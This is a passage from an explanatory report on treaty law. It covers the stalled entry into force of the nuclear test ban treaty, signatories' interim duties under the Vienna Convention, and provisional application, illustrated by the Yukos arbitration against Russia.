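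Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023. The *Draft Final Declaration* (2025) of the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives this date and lists the nine states whose ratification is still needed. Russia presented the withdrawal as restoring parity with the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Years earlier, a Russian scholar cited by Koplow had warned that Russia might not tolerate that imbalance for long. Because the treaty had never entered into force, Russia only had to withdraw its instrument of ratification, not leave the treaty, and it remains a signatory.

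### Who is waiting for whom?

Of the nine missing states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

The US Senate is holding up American ratification, and Russia says it is matching the United States' position. Observers have long speculated that American ratification would lead China and perhaps Israel to ratify, but China has not announced such a policy. Even if the United States, Russia and China all ratified, the treaty would still need six more ratifications to enter into force.

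The Middle Eastern holdouts give reasons that involve each other. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, reports what they told a conference in September 2025. Egypt said it was not viable to call for the test ban's entry into force without also addressing disarmament by the nuclear-armed states and universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require Israel to give up nuclear weapons. Israel said its decision would depend on the regional situation and on a robust verification system in the Middle East. It complained about missing monitoring stations and accused Iran of blocking inspections. Iran rejected the accusation and pointed to Israel's arsenal, but did not explain why it had not ratified the test ban itself.

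Neither India nor Pakistan has signed the test ban treaty. In 2016 Pakistan offered India a binding test ban between the two countries, but this would not resolve India's complaint about unequal treatment, which is directed at the five nuclear-weapon states.

North Korea has refused talks on limiting its nuclear arsenal, although according to Koplow, a senior North Korean official once praised what the treaty's entry into force would do for peace. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, told the 2025 conference that China and Russia did not appear to have encouraged North Korea to join.

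American ratification would therefore be unlikely to lead all the other holdout states to ratify. It would not disarm Israel, complete the monitoring stations in the Middle East or produce the disarmament timetable that India wanted.

### The threats to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. His energy secretary, whose department maintains the weapons, quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia made its own threat late that year. Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

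By 24 September 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear test, and Trump had not repeated his threat to do so. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration took no active steps towards a test in 2026, but he believes the White House is still exploring its options. North Korea remains the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

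The American accusations concern very small explosions, which the monitoring network might not detect. On-site inspections would be the treaty's best means of settling the dispute, but they cannot take place until the missing ratifications bring it into force. As a substitute, Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, proposed in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China let one another's observers bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but are not supposed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. This would not require further Annex 2 ratifications, but all three governments in the dispute would have to agree.

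### What the Article XIV conferences can do

The drafters foresaw a delay. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the states that had ratified it could ask the UN Secretary-General to call a conference. States at the conference could consider how far the condition for entry into force had been met and decide by consensus on lawful measures to speed up ratification. The process repeats each year unless a conference decides otherwise. The two most recent were in 2023 and 2025.

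A conference cannot waive any of the 44 ratifications, shorten the list or put the treaty into force among the states present. States that have only signed may attend as observers, so the decisions are made by governments that have already ratified. In 2025 El Salvador asked what message governments were sending by giving speeches to a practically empty room. That year's draft declaration urged the nine Annex 2 states that have not ratified to do so, and provided for regional seminars, legal assistance and coordinators to encourage new members. Such efforts may have helped with countries that had simply not got round to ratifying, but no Annex 2 state has ratified since 2012.

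### Can willing states get round the clause?

States cannot yet solve this problem by amending Article XIV, because the treaty's amendment procedure does not apply until the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention brings some treaty clauses into effect at adoption, but the amendment procedure is not among them. Even after entry into force, a single party could defeat an amendment by voting against it. Koplow concludes that states would need a separate treaty.

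Provisional application is a partial solution. The signatories have created a preparatory commission and started the monitoring network, although they avoided calling this provisional application. They left out on-site inspections and the procedures for settling disputes. Willing states could agree to apply those parts too, and Koplow notes that a new agreement could let them apply the whole treaty provisionally. He does not recommend this because he wants a ban that is fully in force. Some experts also feared that provisional application would give the holdouts an excuse to delay indefinitely. The 1996 American objection about inspections also remains.

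Koplow proposes an "Implementing Agreement", a second treaty that would incorporate the test ban treaty by reference and add the waiver that negotiators rejected in 1996. A state would have to ratify the original treaty before or when it joined the new one. It could join by signature alone, by a signature that took effect after a year, or by signature and ratification. It would also choose when the test ban should bind it: as soon as possible, after a year, or only when all 44 had ratified. A year after twenty states had accepted the ban without waiting for the 44, it would enter into force among them.

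The main precedent is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It was due to enter into force in November 1994, but industrial countries rejected its rules on deep-sea mining. Governments could not yet amend it, so in July 1994 they negotiated an implementing agreement to rewrite the rules. Shipping states had earlier done something similar with a 1973 convention on pollution from ships. It required ratification by 15 states with half the world's shipping tonnage, but by 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it. In 1978 shipping states absorbed it into a new protocol, and the combined treaty entered into force in 1983.

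These precedents show that the method is lawful, but the political situation was different from the test ban's. Governments rewrote the law of the sea's mining rules to bring in countries that had objected to them, above all the United States. Koplow's agreement would leave the test ban's obligations unchanged and let members go ahead without the objectors. Even the rewritten mining rules have not brought in the United States, which applied them provisionally for four years but did not get the Senate's approval.

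A state that had ratified only the original test ban could complain that the new agreement changed the terms it had accepted, under which the treaty would bind nobody until all 44 required states had ratified it. Koplow answers that the agreement would not bind that state, which has no right to stop others from making commitments among themselves. The agreement would also create practical problems, because two groups of members would share one organisation but have different duties and probably pay different dues. A US president who had already obtained the Senate's approval for the original treaty might have to ask for it again.

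Membership is the larger difficulty. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified the test ban, so only they could join the agreement now without first winning approval for ratification at home. They would gain a right to inspections, but only among members that hardly anybody suspects of testing. The agreement would be worth much more if the United States, Russia and China wanted to bind one another without waiting for North Korea, which is one of the cases Koplow had in mind. Russia had ratified the original treaty when he wrote, but it has since withdrawn its ratification, and the United States and China have not ratified it.

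Koplow also cites a proposal by Thomas Graham, a former American arms control negotiator, for the UN Security Council to impose a test ban by binding resolution. The resolution would not need ratification, but any of the five permanent members could veto it, and three of them are holdouts.

### Would an earlier start have bound the wrong states?

The best defence of Annex 2 is that a test ban would restrain only states that do not conduct nuclear tests if the states that do were left out. The record of past tests supports this argument. The figures below come from Koplow's count, updated to include North Korea's last test.

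| State | Nuclear tests | Last test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | September 1992 | Signed only |
| Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Signed; ratification withdrawn |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed only |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | Not signed |
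| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |

Six of the states that have not ratified the treaty, or have withdrawn their ratification, carried out about 88% of all nuclear tests. If the treaty had entered into force without them, Britain and France would have been the only members that had tested nuclear weapons.

But the clause has not bound the six either. Countries set off about 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and have set off only ten since it opened for signature. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed, were responsible for all ten. Signing carries a duty of restraint, but all five nuclear-weapon states had stopped testing before they signed, three of them by 1992. The treaty may have helped to keep their moratoria going. The near-absence of tests shows that restraint is possible without a treaty in force, but the events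 of 2025 are a reason to doubt that it will last.

A looser condition could have produced a working treaty. If ratification by any 30 of the 44 Annex 2 states had been enough, Chile's ratification on 12 July 2000 would have met the threshold, and the treaty would have entered into force on 8 January 2001 with Russia, Britain and France as parties. Russia would have been open to inspection, and in 2023 it would have had to withdraw from a treaty in force, a more serious step than revoking its ratification. But Russia might not have ratified in 2000 on those terms. Because all 44 states had to ratify, Russia could do so safely, knowing the treaty would not bind it before it bound the United States and China.

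France and China did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Both eventually moved their tests underground, as the treaty required of its members. Koplow points out that the 1963 treaty would still not be in force if it had a rule like Annex 2.

Shortening the list of states that must ratify would not have been enough to bring the treaty into force, although the list's length gets most of the blame. If only the five nuclear-weapon states had been listed, the treaty would still lack ratifications from the United States, China and now Russia. The American proposal, applied to the 44 listed states, would have required 42 ratifications, and no more than 36 of them have ever ratified at one time. The treaty would be in force today only if the negotiators had let it take effect without the United States, and in 1996 several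 of the governments whose tests they most wanted to stop would probably have refused to sign such a treaty.

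## What must a signatory refrain from before it ratifies?

The United States, China and Russia have signed the test ban treaty, but it has not entered into force, so its ban on nuclear explosions does not yet bind any state. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signing obliges them only not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

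The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but the duty in Article 18 still binds it because the article restates customary international law. Lawyers now treat this duty as law, though Rydberg (2024) notes in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* that they first thought of it as a moral one.

A signatory's duty before ratification is much narrower than a party's obligations under the treaty. Rydberg quotes an argument that states that had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention already had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including those on producing and using chemical weapons. Even on that broad reading, a signatory did not have to declare its stockpile, start destroying it or admit inspectors.

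### Three tests of a breach

The word "defeat" suggests a high bar, but the Vienna Convention does not define it. In *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019) complain that the article leaves open when a state has breached it. Lawyers have proposed several tests, based on the state's motives, the effect on the treaty's future, or the treaty's central promise. These tests can give different answers, for example if a state that has signed the test ban sets off a nuclear explosion underground.

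A state fails a bad-faith test if it tries to benefit from other signatories' restraint while making its own promise worthless. A government that rushed through a series of nuclear explosions just before the treaty took effect, to finish a new warhead, would fail. A government that carried out an explosion because it believed a rival had done so, which is roughly the reason President Trump gave in October 2025, could reply that it wanted parity and was not cheating anyone. Motives are also hard to prove, so the legal scholar Klabbers argues for a test of "manifest intent", in which bad faith is judged by the state's visible conduct. Under that test, the government would need a very good explanation, because a nuclear test is a deliberate act.

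Another test is whether the act would make later performance of the treaty impossible or pointless. Hersch Lauterpacht, who worked on the law of treaties for the United Nations in the 1950s, gave the example of a state that agrees to hand over territory and then, before ratifying, disposes of all the public property meant to go with it. A single nuclear explosion does not fit this pattern well, because the state could still stop testing when the treaty started, and its promise to stop would be worth nearly as much as before. A long series of explosions might be a breach if it supplied all the data the state needed for its next generation of weapons. A single explosion might also be a breach if it led other countries to test. Lederer reported that the UN's disarmament chief raised this danger in August 2026.

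The strictest test is whether the act violates the treaty's core obligation. In the test ban treaty this is Article I, the ban on nuclear explosions, so any nuclear explosion would be a breach, whatever its size or motive. Rietiker (2017) takes this view in *The (Il?)legality of Nuclear Weapons Tests Under International Law*. The view also has older support. In 1935 a group of Harvard lawyers considered it a breach for a state to agree not to fortify a place on its frontier and then build fortifications there before ratifying, although the state could presumably have torn them down again.

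The problem with this strict test is that it comes close to bringing a treaty's main article into force on signature, so ratification would change much less. Rydberg takes a middle position, arguing that a treaty's object and purpose can be broader than its core provisions, but that violating one of those provisions may be serious enough to defeat the whole treaty. For a treaty that consists mainly of a single promise, the middle position and the strict test will usually give the same result.

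In a joint statement on 15 September 2016, the five nuclear-weapon states agreed that a nuclear test would defeat the object and purpose of the test ban. The UN Security Council recognised the statement in Resolution 2310 eight days later. Any of the five would now find it hard to defend a test of its own by arguing for a looser standard. Rietiker does not think the resolution made nuclear tests illegal in themselves, so the statement matters mainly as evidence of how these governments read the treaty.

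Article 18 does not bind India, Pakistan and North Korea, because they never signed the treaty, and Carlson (2019) calls it disputable whether the test ban has become customary law. The Security Council has condemned North Korea's tests as a threat to peace. But Rietiker points out that it did not call them a violation of international law, which is how it described the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

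### Ending the duty with a letter

Article 18 does not specify how a signatory should make clear that it will not join. At the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way was to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Critics replied that this would make the article useless, since any signatory that breached the obligation would free itself from it by doing so.

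Governments have mostly ended their duty as signatories by sending a letter. In 2002 the Bush administration informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and so had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". Sudan used the same formula for the Rome Statute in 2008. In July 2019 the Trump administration sent an almost identical letter about the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had signed in 2013. People often call this "unsigning", but a state that sends such a letter can still join the treaty later.

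When Russia gave up on START II in June 2002, its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound to refrain from actions that would deprive the treaty of its object. This implies that Russia thought it had been under that duty since signing in 1993.

The United States has not sent a letter of this kind about the test ban. After the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Secretary of State Albright assured several signatories, including China and Russia, that the United States would keep meeting its obligations as a signatory. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty, but the Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that his administration never told the Secretary-General that the United States was free to test. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, the Trump administration has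 declared that it will not ask the Senate to approve ratification.

That declaration is probably not enough to end the duty. Rydberg argues that a state must express its intention publicly and with some formality, preferably by notifying the depositary. A president's decision not to seek the Senate's approval does not prevent a successor from seeking it. The United States also stayed in the treaty's preparatory commission after the 1999 vote, which suggests that it had not renounced the treaty.

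Still, a signatory could easily end the duty. On Rydberg's account, it stops on the day the depositary receives the signatory's notification, so the signatory could test that same day. If the test ban were in force, a party that wanted to leave would have to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

### Has entry into force been "unduly delayed"?

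States that have ratified can be released from the duty if entry into force takes too long, but the Vienna Convention sets no time limit. The conference rejected a twelve-month limit proposed by Argentina, Ecuador and Uruguay. Even the Mine Ban Convention, which entered into force quickly, would have exceeded that limit for the earliest states to ratify it, releasing them from the duty before the convention started.

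Rietiker thought in 2017 that the test ban's entry into force had already been unduly delayed. He reasons that arms control treaties depend on reciprocity. When Britain, France and Russia ratified, they could expect the United States and China to follow, so in his view they cannot be held to a one-sided bargain forever. However, states that have ratified keep confirming at the Article XIV conferences that they will not act against the treaty's object and purpose. Koplow (2023), in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*, says only that a state could perhaps declare the delay undue.

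A state that argued the duty had lapsed would have a good case, because thirty years is a very long delay in the ordinary sense of the words. But if governments that have ratified continue to accept the duty, it makes little sense to say that it lapsed on some unknown date.

The exception also has an odd result, because it appears only in the rule for states that have ratified. If Rietiker is right, Article 18 might no longer bar Britain and France from testing, while the United States and China, which only signed, would still have to refrain. One could argue that Britain and France are also signatories and so remain bound by the rule for signatories, but Koplow reads that rule as covering only the period between signature and ratification.

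### Can a state take back its ratification?

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, although neither that treaty nor the Vienna Convention provides for a state to do so before entry into force. Koplow describes such withdrawals as rare but accepted. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, has occasionally allowed them. Gragl and Fitzmaurice record that Malaysia withdrew its ratification of the Rome Statute in the spring of 2019, weeks before the statute would have bound it on 1 June.

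It is reasonable to argue that a state should be allowed to withdraw its ratification before a treaty enters into force, because no other state has to perform anything in return yet and most arms treaties let their parties leave later anyway. But other governments may have ratified because the first one did, and if the treaty needs a set number of ratifications, a withdrawal can also delay its entry into force for everyone. If a state withdrew during the waiting period after the last required ratification, the others would not know whether their starting date still held, because Article 24 does not address this.

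Other governments have accepted Russia's withdrawal of its ratification, since they now list Russia among the states whose ratification is missing. Koplow concludes that the withdrawal most likely had no practical legal effect, because Russia is still a signatory and must still refrain from testing. If anything, the withdrawal weakened Russia's legal position. Before it, Russia could have argued that the delay in the treaty's entry into force had released it from this obligation, though it never did. To be released as a signatory, it has to say that it will not join the treaty.

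### The gearbox case

Courts have seldom had to decide what a signatory must refrain from before it ratifies. The closest case is *Opel Austria GmbH v Council of the European Union* (1997), in which the EU's Court of First Instance ruled on a tariff on car parts.

The European Economic Area agreement was to abolish customs duties between the European Community and several neighbouring countries, including Austria. The Community was the last to deposit its approval, on 13 December 1993, and everyone then knew that the agreement would start on 1 January 1994. On 20 December the Council, which represents the member governments, put a duty of 4.9% on a type of gearbox made by General Motors Austria, because it considered that Austria's subsidies for the factory distorted competition. The company, later renamed Opel Austria, asked the court to annul the duty.

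The Council replied that the rule in Article 18 concerns relations between states and gives companies no rights. The court held that the rule expresses a customary principle of good faith, which bound the Community. It then linked this principle to the protection of legitimate expectations in Community law. Once the Community had approved the agreement and the starting date was known, a trader could challenge any new measure that conflicted with provisions that would apply directly to that trader. The court annulled the duty because it conflicted with the agreement's ban on customs duties.

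The court applied the idea behind Article 18 more than its wording. A small duty on one company's gearboxes could not have defeated the object and purpose of an agreement covering most of western Europe. The court asked only whether the duty was contrary to a particular provision, which is much easier to prove. The company also had a court it could go to, and the agreement was due to start in twelve days. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever found a violation of Article 18 itself.

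### Restraint as a matter of policy

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of two unratified treaties for years, mainly because each wanted the other to do the same.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union on 3 July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was supposed to apply from 31 March 1976, but neither country had ratified the treaty by then. Each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit anyway. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after signature.

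During the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. They relied on earthquake sensors, but the strength of an explosion's signal depends on the rock around it. To address this, the treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data about their test sites, but only when they ratified it. They had adopted the limit without the means of checking it, and the dispute continued until they agreed on better verification in 1990.

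SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited long-range nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. Each government said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did. President Reagan had campaigned against the treaty and would not seek ratification, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine to stay within one of the treaty's limits.

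Article 18 does not explain this behaviour well. By 1982 Reagan had arguably made clear that the United States would not join the treaty, which would have ended the legal duty, but the restraint continued for four more years. The promise also followed the treaty's exact limits, which went beyond what Article 18 would have required. But Reagan could drop the promise whenever he liked. In May 1986 he announced that SALT would no longer guide American decisions, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded a limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles.

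The restraint also did little to reduce existing arsenals. At signature the Soviet Union had 2,504 long-range missile launchers and bombers. SALT II would have required it to cut them to 2,250 by the end of 1981 if the treaty had been in force, but it did not make that cut while the treaty was pending. Both sides found it easier to avoid building more than to destroy what they had, and Article 18 would not have required the Soviet Union to destroy anything.

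### A duty that nobody can inspect

If a signatory did test, another state would have few legal remedies. It could protest, or take the case to the International Court of Justice if both sides accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States, Russia and China do not accept that jurisdiction in general, so the court would probably never hear a case against one of them.

Before that, someone would have to establish that a test had taken place. The American allegations, which China and Russia deny, concern a suspected explosion at China's Lop Nor site and Russian experiments that release nuclear energy. VCDNP (2026), a briefing from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that even very small releases would violate the test ban's "zero-yield" standard. According to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, monitoring data from 22 June 2020, the date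 of the alleged Chinese test, do not conclusively show a nuclear explosion.

The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, counts 187 signatories that must respect the treaty's object and purpose. None of them can demand an inspection under Article 18, and China does not have to prove that it has complied.

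## What does it mean to apply a treaty provisionally?

Governments can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. A state that applies an article provisionally has to do what the article requires, which is more than a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Most treaties applied this way have only two parties, and many concern trade. Britain and the European Union signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began to apply it provisionally two days later, although the European Parliament did not approve it until late April 2021.

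Article 25 of the Vienna Convention permits provisional application if the treaty provides for it or if the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed on a different rule.

### Why the drafters wrote "application"

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the Vienna Convention from 1950 to 1966. The commission's final draft allowed a treaty to "enter into force provisionally", a phrase that many treaties already used. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who led the later stages, said that governments typically did this when a matter was urgent or parliament was almost certain to approve.

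The UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013), a history of Article 25, shows that members of the International Law Commission disagreed about the phrase "provisional entry into force". In 1965 Paul Reuter called it "quite incorrect". He argued that when a treaty enters into force, all of it takes effect, including its final clauses, whereas governments usually wanted only to start applying its substantive rules at once. Roberto Ago thought there were two practices. Some treaties did enter into force on signature and would lapse if ratification failed. Others were not yet in force, and states applied some of their clauses under a separate, secondary agreement. Waldock considered the difference mainly one of doctrine and kept the older phrase.

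At the Vienna conference in 1968, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia proposed replacing "entry into force" with "application". Czechoslovakia argued that a treaty could hardly enter into force twice. The change passed by 72 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iraq objected that the legal position was the same under either wording and that only the timing differed.

Provisional application does not have all the effects of entry into force. If a treaty gives its parties ten years from entry into force to destroy a stockpile, provisional application does not start the ten years unless the states agree that it should. Nor does applying a treaty provisionally count as one of the ratifications required for entry into force.

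The drafters also considered a time limit. In 1956 Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor, proposed that the obligation should end if full entry into force was "unreasonably delayed" or clearly no longer probable. In 1962 Waldock proposed letting a state leave on six months' notice after an unreasonable delay. The conference adopted neither proposal and instead let a state leave at any time, but only by giving notice that it did not intend to become a party.

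### What the 2021 Guide settles

Article 25 does not specify whether provisional application is binding, and the Netherlands had pointed out in the 1960s that the term could describe a non-binding arrangement. The International Law Commission returned to the subject in 2012 and adopted 12 guidelines in 2021. The resulting *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* is not itself binding. It mostly restates existing law but also makes some recommendations.

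States can agree to provisional application in the treaty itself, in a separate treaty, or through a resolution of a conference or international organisation. A state can also offer to apply a treaty provisionally, but the other states must expressly accept. States that did not negotiate the treaty can also take part. Provisional application starts whenever the states choose, for instance on signature, on a fixed date, or when a state notifies the depositary.

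Under guideline 6, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise, and they must perform it in good faith. The obligation applies between the states that apply the treaty provisionally, and may also apply between them and states for which the treaty is already in force. A state that breaches it is responsible under international law, as with any other obligation. The obligation is much broader than the duty in Article 18, which a signatory can meet without applying most of the treaty.

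Provisional application normally ends for a state when the treaty enters into force for that state or when the state gives notice that it will not become a party. The Commission also accepts other grounds for ending or suspending it. For example, a state might stop applying a treaty provisionally but still intend to ratify it, or might suspend provisional application only towards another state that has seriously breached the treaty.

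The Commission declined to set a notice period for ending provisional application, because it wanted flexibility and found too little practice to support a rule. A state can therefore stop immediately unless the treaty provides otherwise. This is a serious weakness in a treaty that relies on inspections, since a government could end its obligations on the day inspectors asked to come. Under guideline 9, however, rights and obligations that arose during provisional application survive its end, so leaving does not cancel claims about a state's earlier conduct.

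Three of the guidelines deal with domestic law. A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform what it has agreed to apply. It also cannot argue that its consent was invalid because the wrong official or body gave it, unless this violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance and the violation was obvious to other states. But states can write limits from domestic law into the agreement, and those limits then define what they have promised.

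### Whole treaties and selected articles

Drafters must decide how much of the treaty will apply provisionally and whether each state must opt in. The model clauses that the International Law Commission attached to the Guide show how much practice varies.

| Agreement | What applies provisionally | How a state comes to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sava River Basin amendments (2004) | The whole agreement | Automatically, from signature |
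| Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | The whole treaty, within limits set by domestic law | Automatically, unless the state opts out when signing |
| UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) | The whole agreement | By written notice to the depositary |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Articles 6 and 7, on prohibited exports and the assessment of others | By declaration when signing or ratifying |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Article 1, the basic prohibitions | By declaration when ratifying |

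Automatic provisional application covers every signatory that does not opt out, including governments that have given the clause little thought. An opt-in covers only the states that choose it, but their consent is harder to dispute later because they gave it deliberately.

Treaties also differ in when a government can declare provisional application. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, it can do so when it signs, before its parliament has voted. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, it can do so only when it ratifies, by which time its parliament should have given any approval needed. The cluster munitions clause therefore lets a country apply the treaty provisionally while it waits for other countries to ratify, but not while it waits for its own parliament.

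Applying only some articles provisionally lets states start with a simple prohibition and leave budgets, voting rules and new institutions until later. This works best if the chosen articles can operate without the rest of the treaty. An export ban can, but a promise to accept inspections is of little use without an organisation to carry them out.

### Russia and the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in the energy industry. Article 13 restricts expropriation, and Article 26 lets an investor take a government to international arbitration. Russia signed the treaty on 17 December 1994. The Russian government sent it to the Duma in August 1996, but the Duma never approved it (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Revival of the Yukos Awards against Russia*, 2020). The treaty entered into force among other states in April 1998.

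Russia nevertheless had obligations under Article 45. Each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally, but only "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent" with the country's domestic law, which the article defines to include regulations as well as statutes and the constitution. A signatory could opt out by making a declaration when it signed, though it would then lose the benefits of provisional application. Russia made no such declaration.

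Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian authorities imposed very large tax demands on Yukos, then one of the country's biggest oil companies, and auctioned off one of its main production businesses. Yukos went bankrupt in August 2006. Three of its shareholders, two companies in Cyprus and one in the Isle of Man, had begun arbitration in The Hague in 2004 under Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty. Russia notified the other states in August 2009 that it would not become a party to the treaty, but by then it had applied the treaty provisionally for more than 14 years and the events in dispute were over. Under Article 45, investments made during that period also remained protected for another twenty years.

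In July 2014 the tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50.02 billion. It found that the only purposes of the tax measures were to remove Yukos's chairman, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, as a potential political opponent of President Putin and to acquire the company's assets. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, arguing mainly that it had never agreed to arbitrate.

### How the courts read the limiting clause

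The first dispute was over what had to be consistent with Russian law. The shareholders argued that only the principle of provisional application had to be, so the whole Energy Charter Treaty applied if Russian law allowed the government to apply treaties provisionally. Russia argued that each article had to be consistent, so the arbitration clause could be inapplicable while other articles applied. The tribunal called these the "all or nothing" and "piecemeal" approaches.

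Bitter explains in *The Arbitration Option in Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty* how each side could find support in the same sentence. The tribunal adopted the all-or-nothing reading because "such provisional application" refers back to applying "this Treaty", which means all of it. It also thought an international obligation should not depend on the details of each country's law without clear wording to that effect. The Hague District Court preferred the piecemeal reading because "to the extent that" implies that part of the treaty could apply and part not. It added that a country's regulations, unlike its constitution, are unlikely to forbid provisional application in principle, so the word "regulations" would serve little purpose on the tribunal's reading.

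On appeal the shareholders proposed a compromise, under which the whole treaty applies except for any kind of provision that domestic law specifically excludes from provisional application. The Hague Court of Appeal adopted this reading, which makes sense of both phrases.

Suppose a country's law allows treaties to be applied provisionally but forbids the arbitration of tax disputes. On the all-or-nothing reading, a treaty's arbitration clause applies in full. On the piecemeal reading, it does not apply to tax disputes. On the compromise reading, it applies in full unless the law also excludes clauses of that kind from provisional application.

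| Date | Tribunal or court | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Arbitral tribunal | All or nothing | The case can proceed; awards follow in July 2014 |
| April 2016 | Hague District Court | Piecemeal | Awards set aside |
| February 2020 | Hague Court of Appeal | Compromise | Awards reinstated |
| November 2021 | Dutch Supreme Court | Compromise, as a preliminary view | Consent to arbitrate confirmed; fraud claim sent to Amsterdam |
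| February 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | No longer in dispute | Fraud claim rejected |
| October 2025 | Dutch Supreme Court | No longer in dispute | Russia's last appeal rejected |

The second dispute, over the meaning of "inconsistent", mattered more to the result. The Hague District Court (2016) quashed the awards, holding that this kind of arbitration was inconsistent with Russian law if that law provided no legal basis for it, even if Russian law did not forbid it. The Court of Appeal replied that this test would deprive provisional application of much of its practical meaning. Treaties commonly create rights and procedures that domestic law lacks, and hardly any of these could apply before ratification under the District Court's test.

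The Court of Appeal also checked the arbitration clause under Russia's piecemeal reading and found no conflict with Russian law, because Russian foreign investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly allowed international arbitration. The tribunal had reached the same conclusion after a similar check in 2009. The choice between the readings therefore did not decide the case.

That allowed the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) to leave the choice partly open. It thought the compromise reading was correct, but not so clearly that it could settle the matter without asking the Court of Justice of the European Union. It did not need to ask, because Russia lost on either reading. "Not inconsistent" meant that the treaty and domestic law must not conflict, but domestic law did not need to contain a matching rule.

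The ruling on consent to arbitration was final by 2021, according to the Supreme Court's summary, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021). The court sent the case to Amsterdam only because the Court of Appeal had refused to consider Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Amsterdam judges found that Russia had raised the allegations too late and that they were in any case irrelevant or too weak to change the outcome, the law firm De Brauw (2024) reported. The Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal on 17 October 2025 and called its decision "a definitive end" to the dispute over the awards (AP, 2025).

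*Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, estimates that Russia now owes more than $65 billion, including interest. The shareholders are still trying to collect it abroad. In March 2026 the High Court in London confirmed their right to enforce the awards, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia has appealed, and Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal ordered it to provide nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. A parallel case in Washington is also undecided.

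The Yukos case is strong evidence that provisional application can have the same financial consequences as ratification. It is weaker evidence about arms treaties, because few of them let a private company sue a government or give a tribunal power to award damages.

### Can a government bind the country before parliament votes?

Several governments at Vienna objected that provisional application would let ministers commit a country before its legislature had approved the treaty. Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay said they could not support the article because it conflicted with their constitutions. Greece warned of clashes between international and constitutional law. The conference still adopted the article in 1969, by 87 votes to 1 with 13 abstentions.

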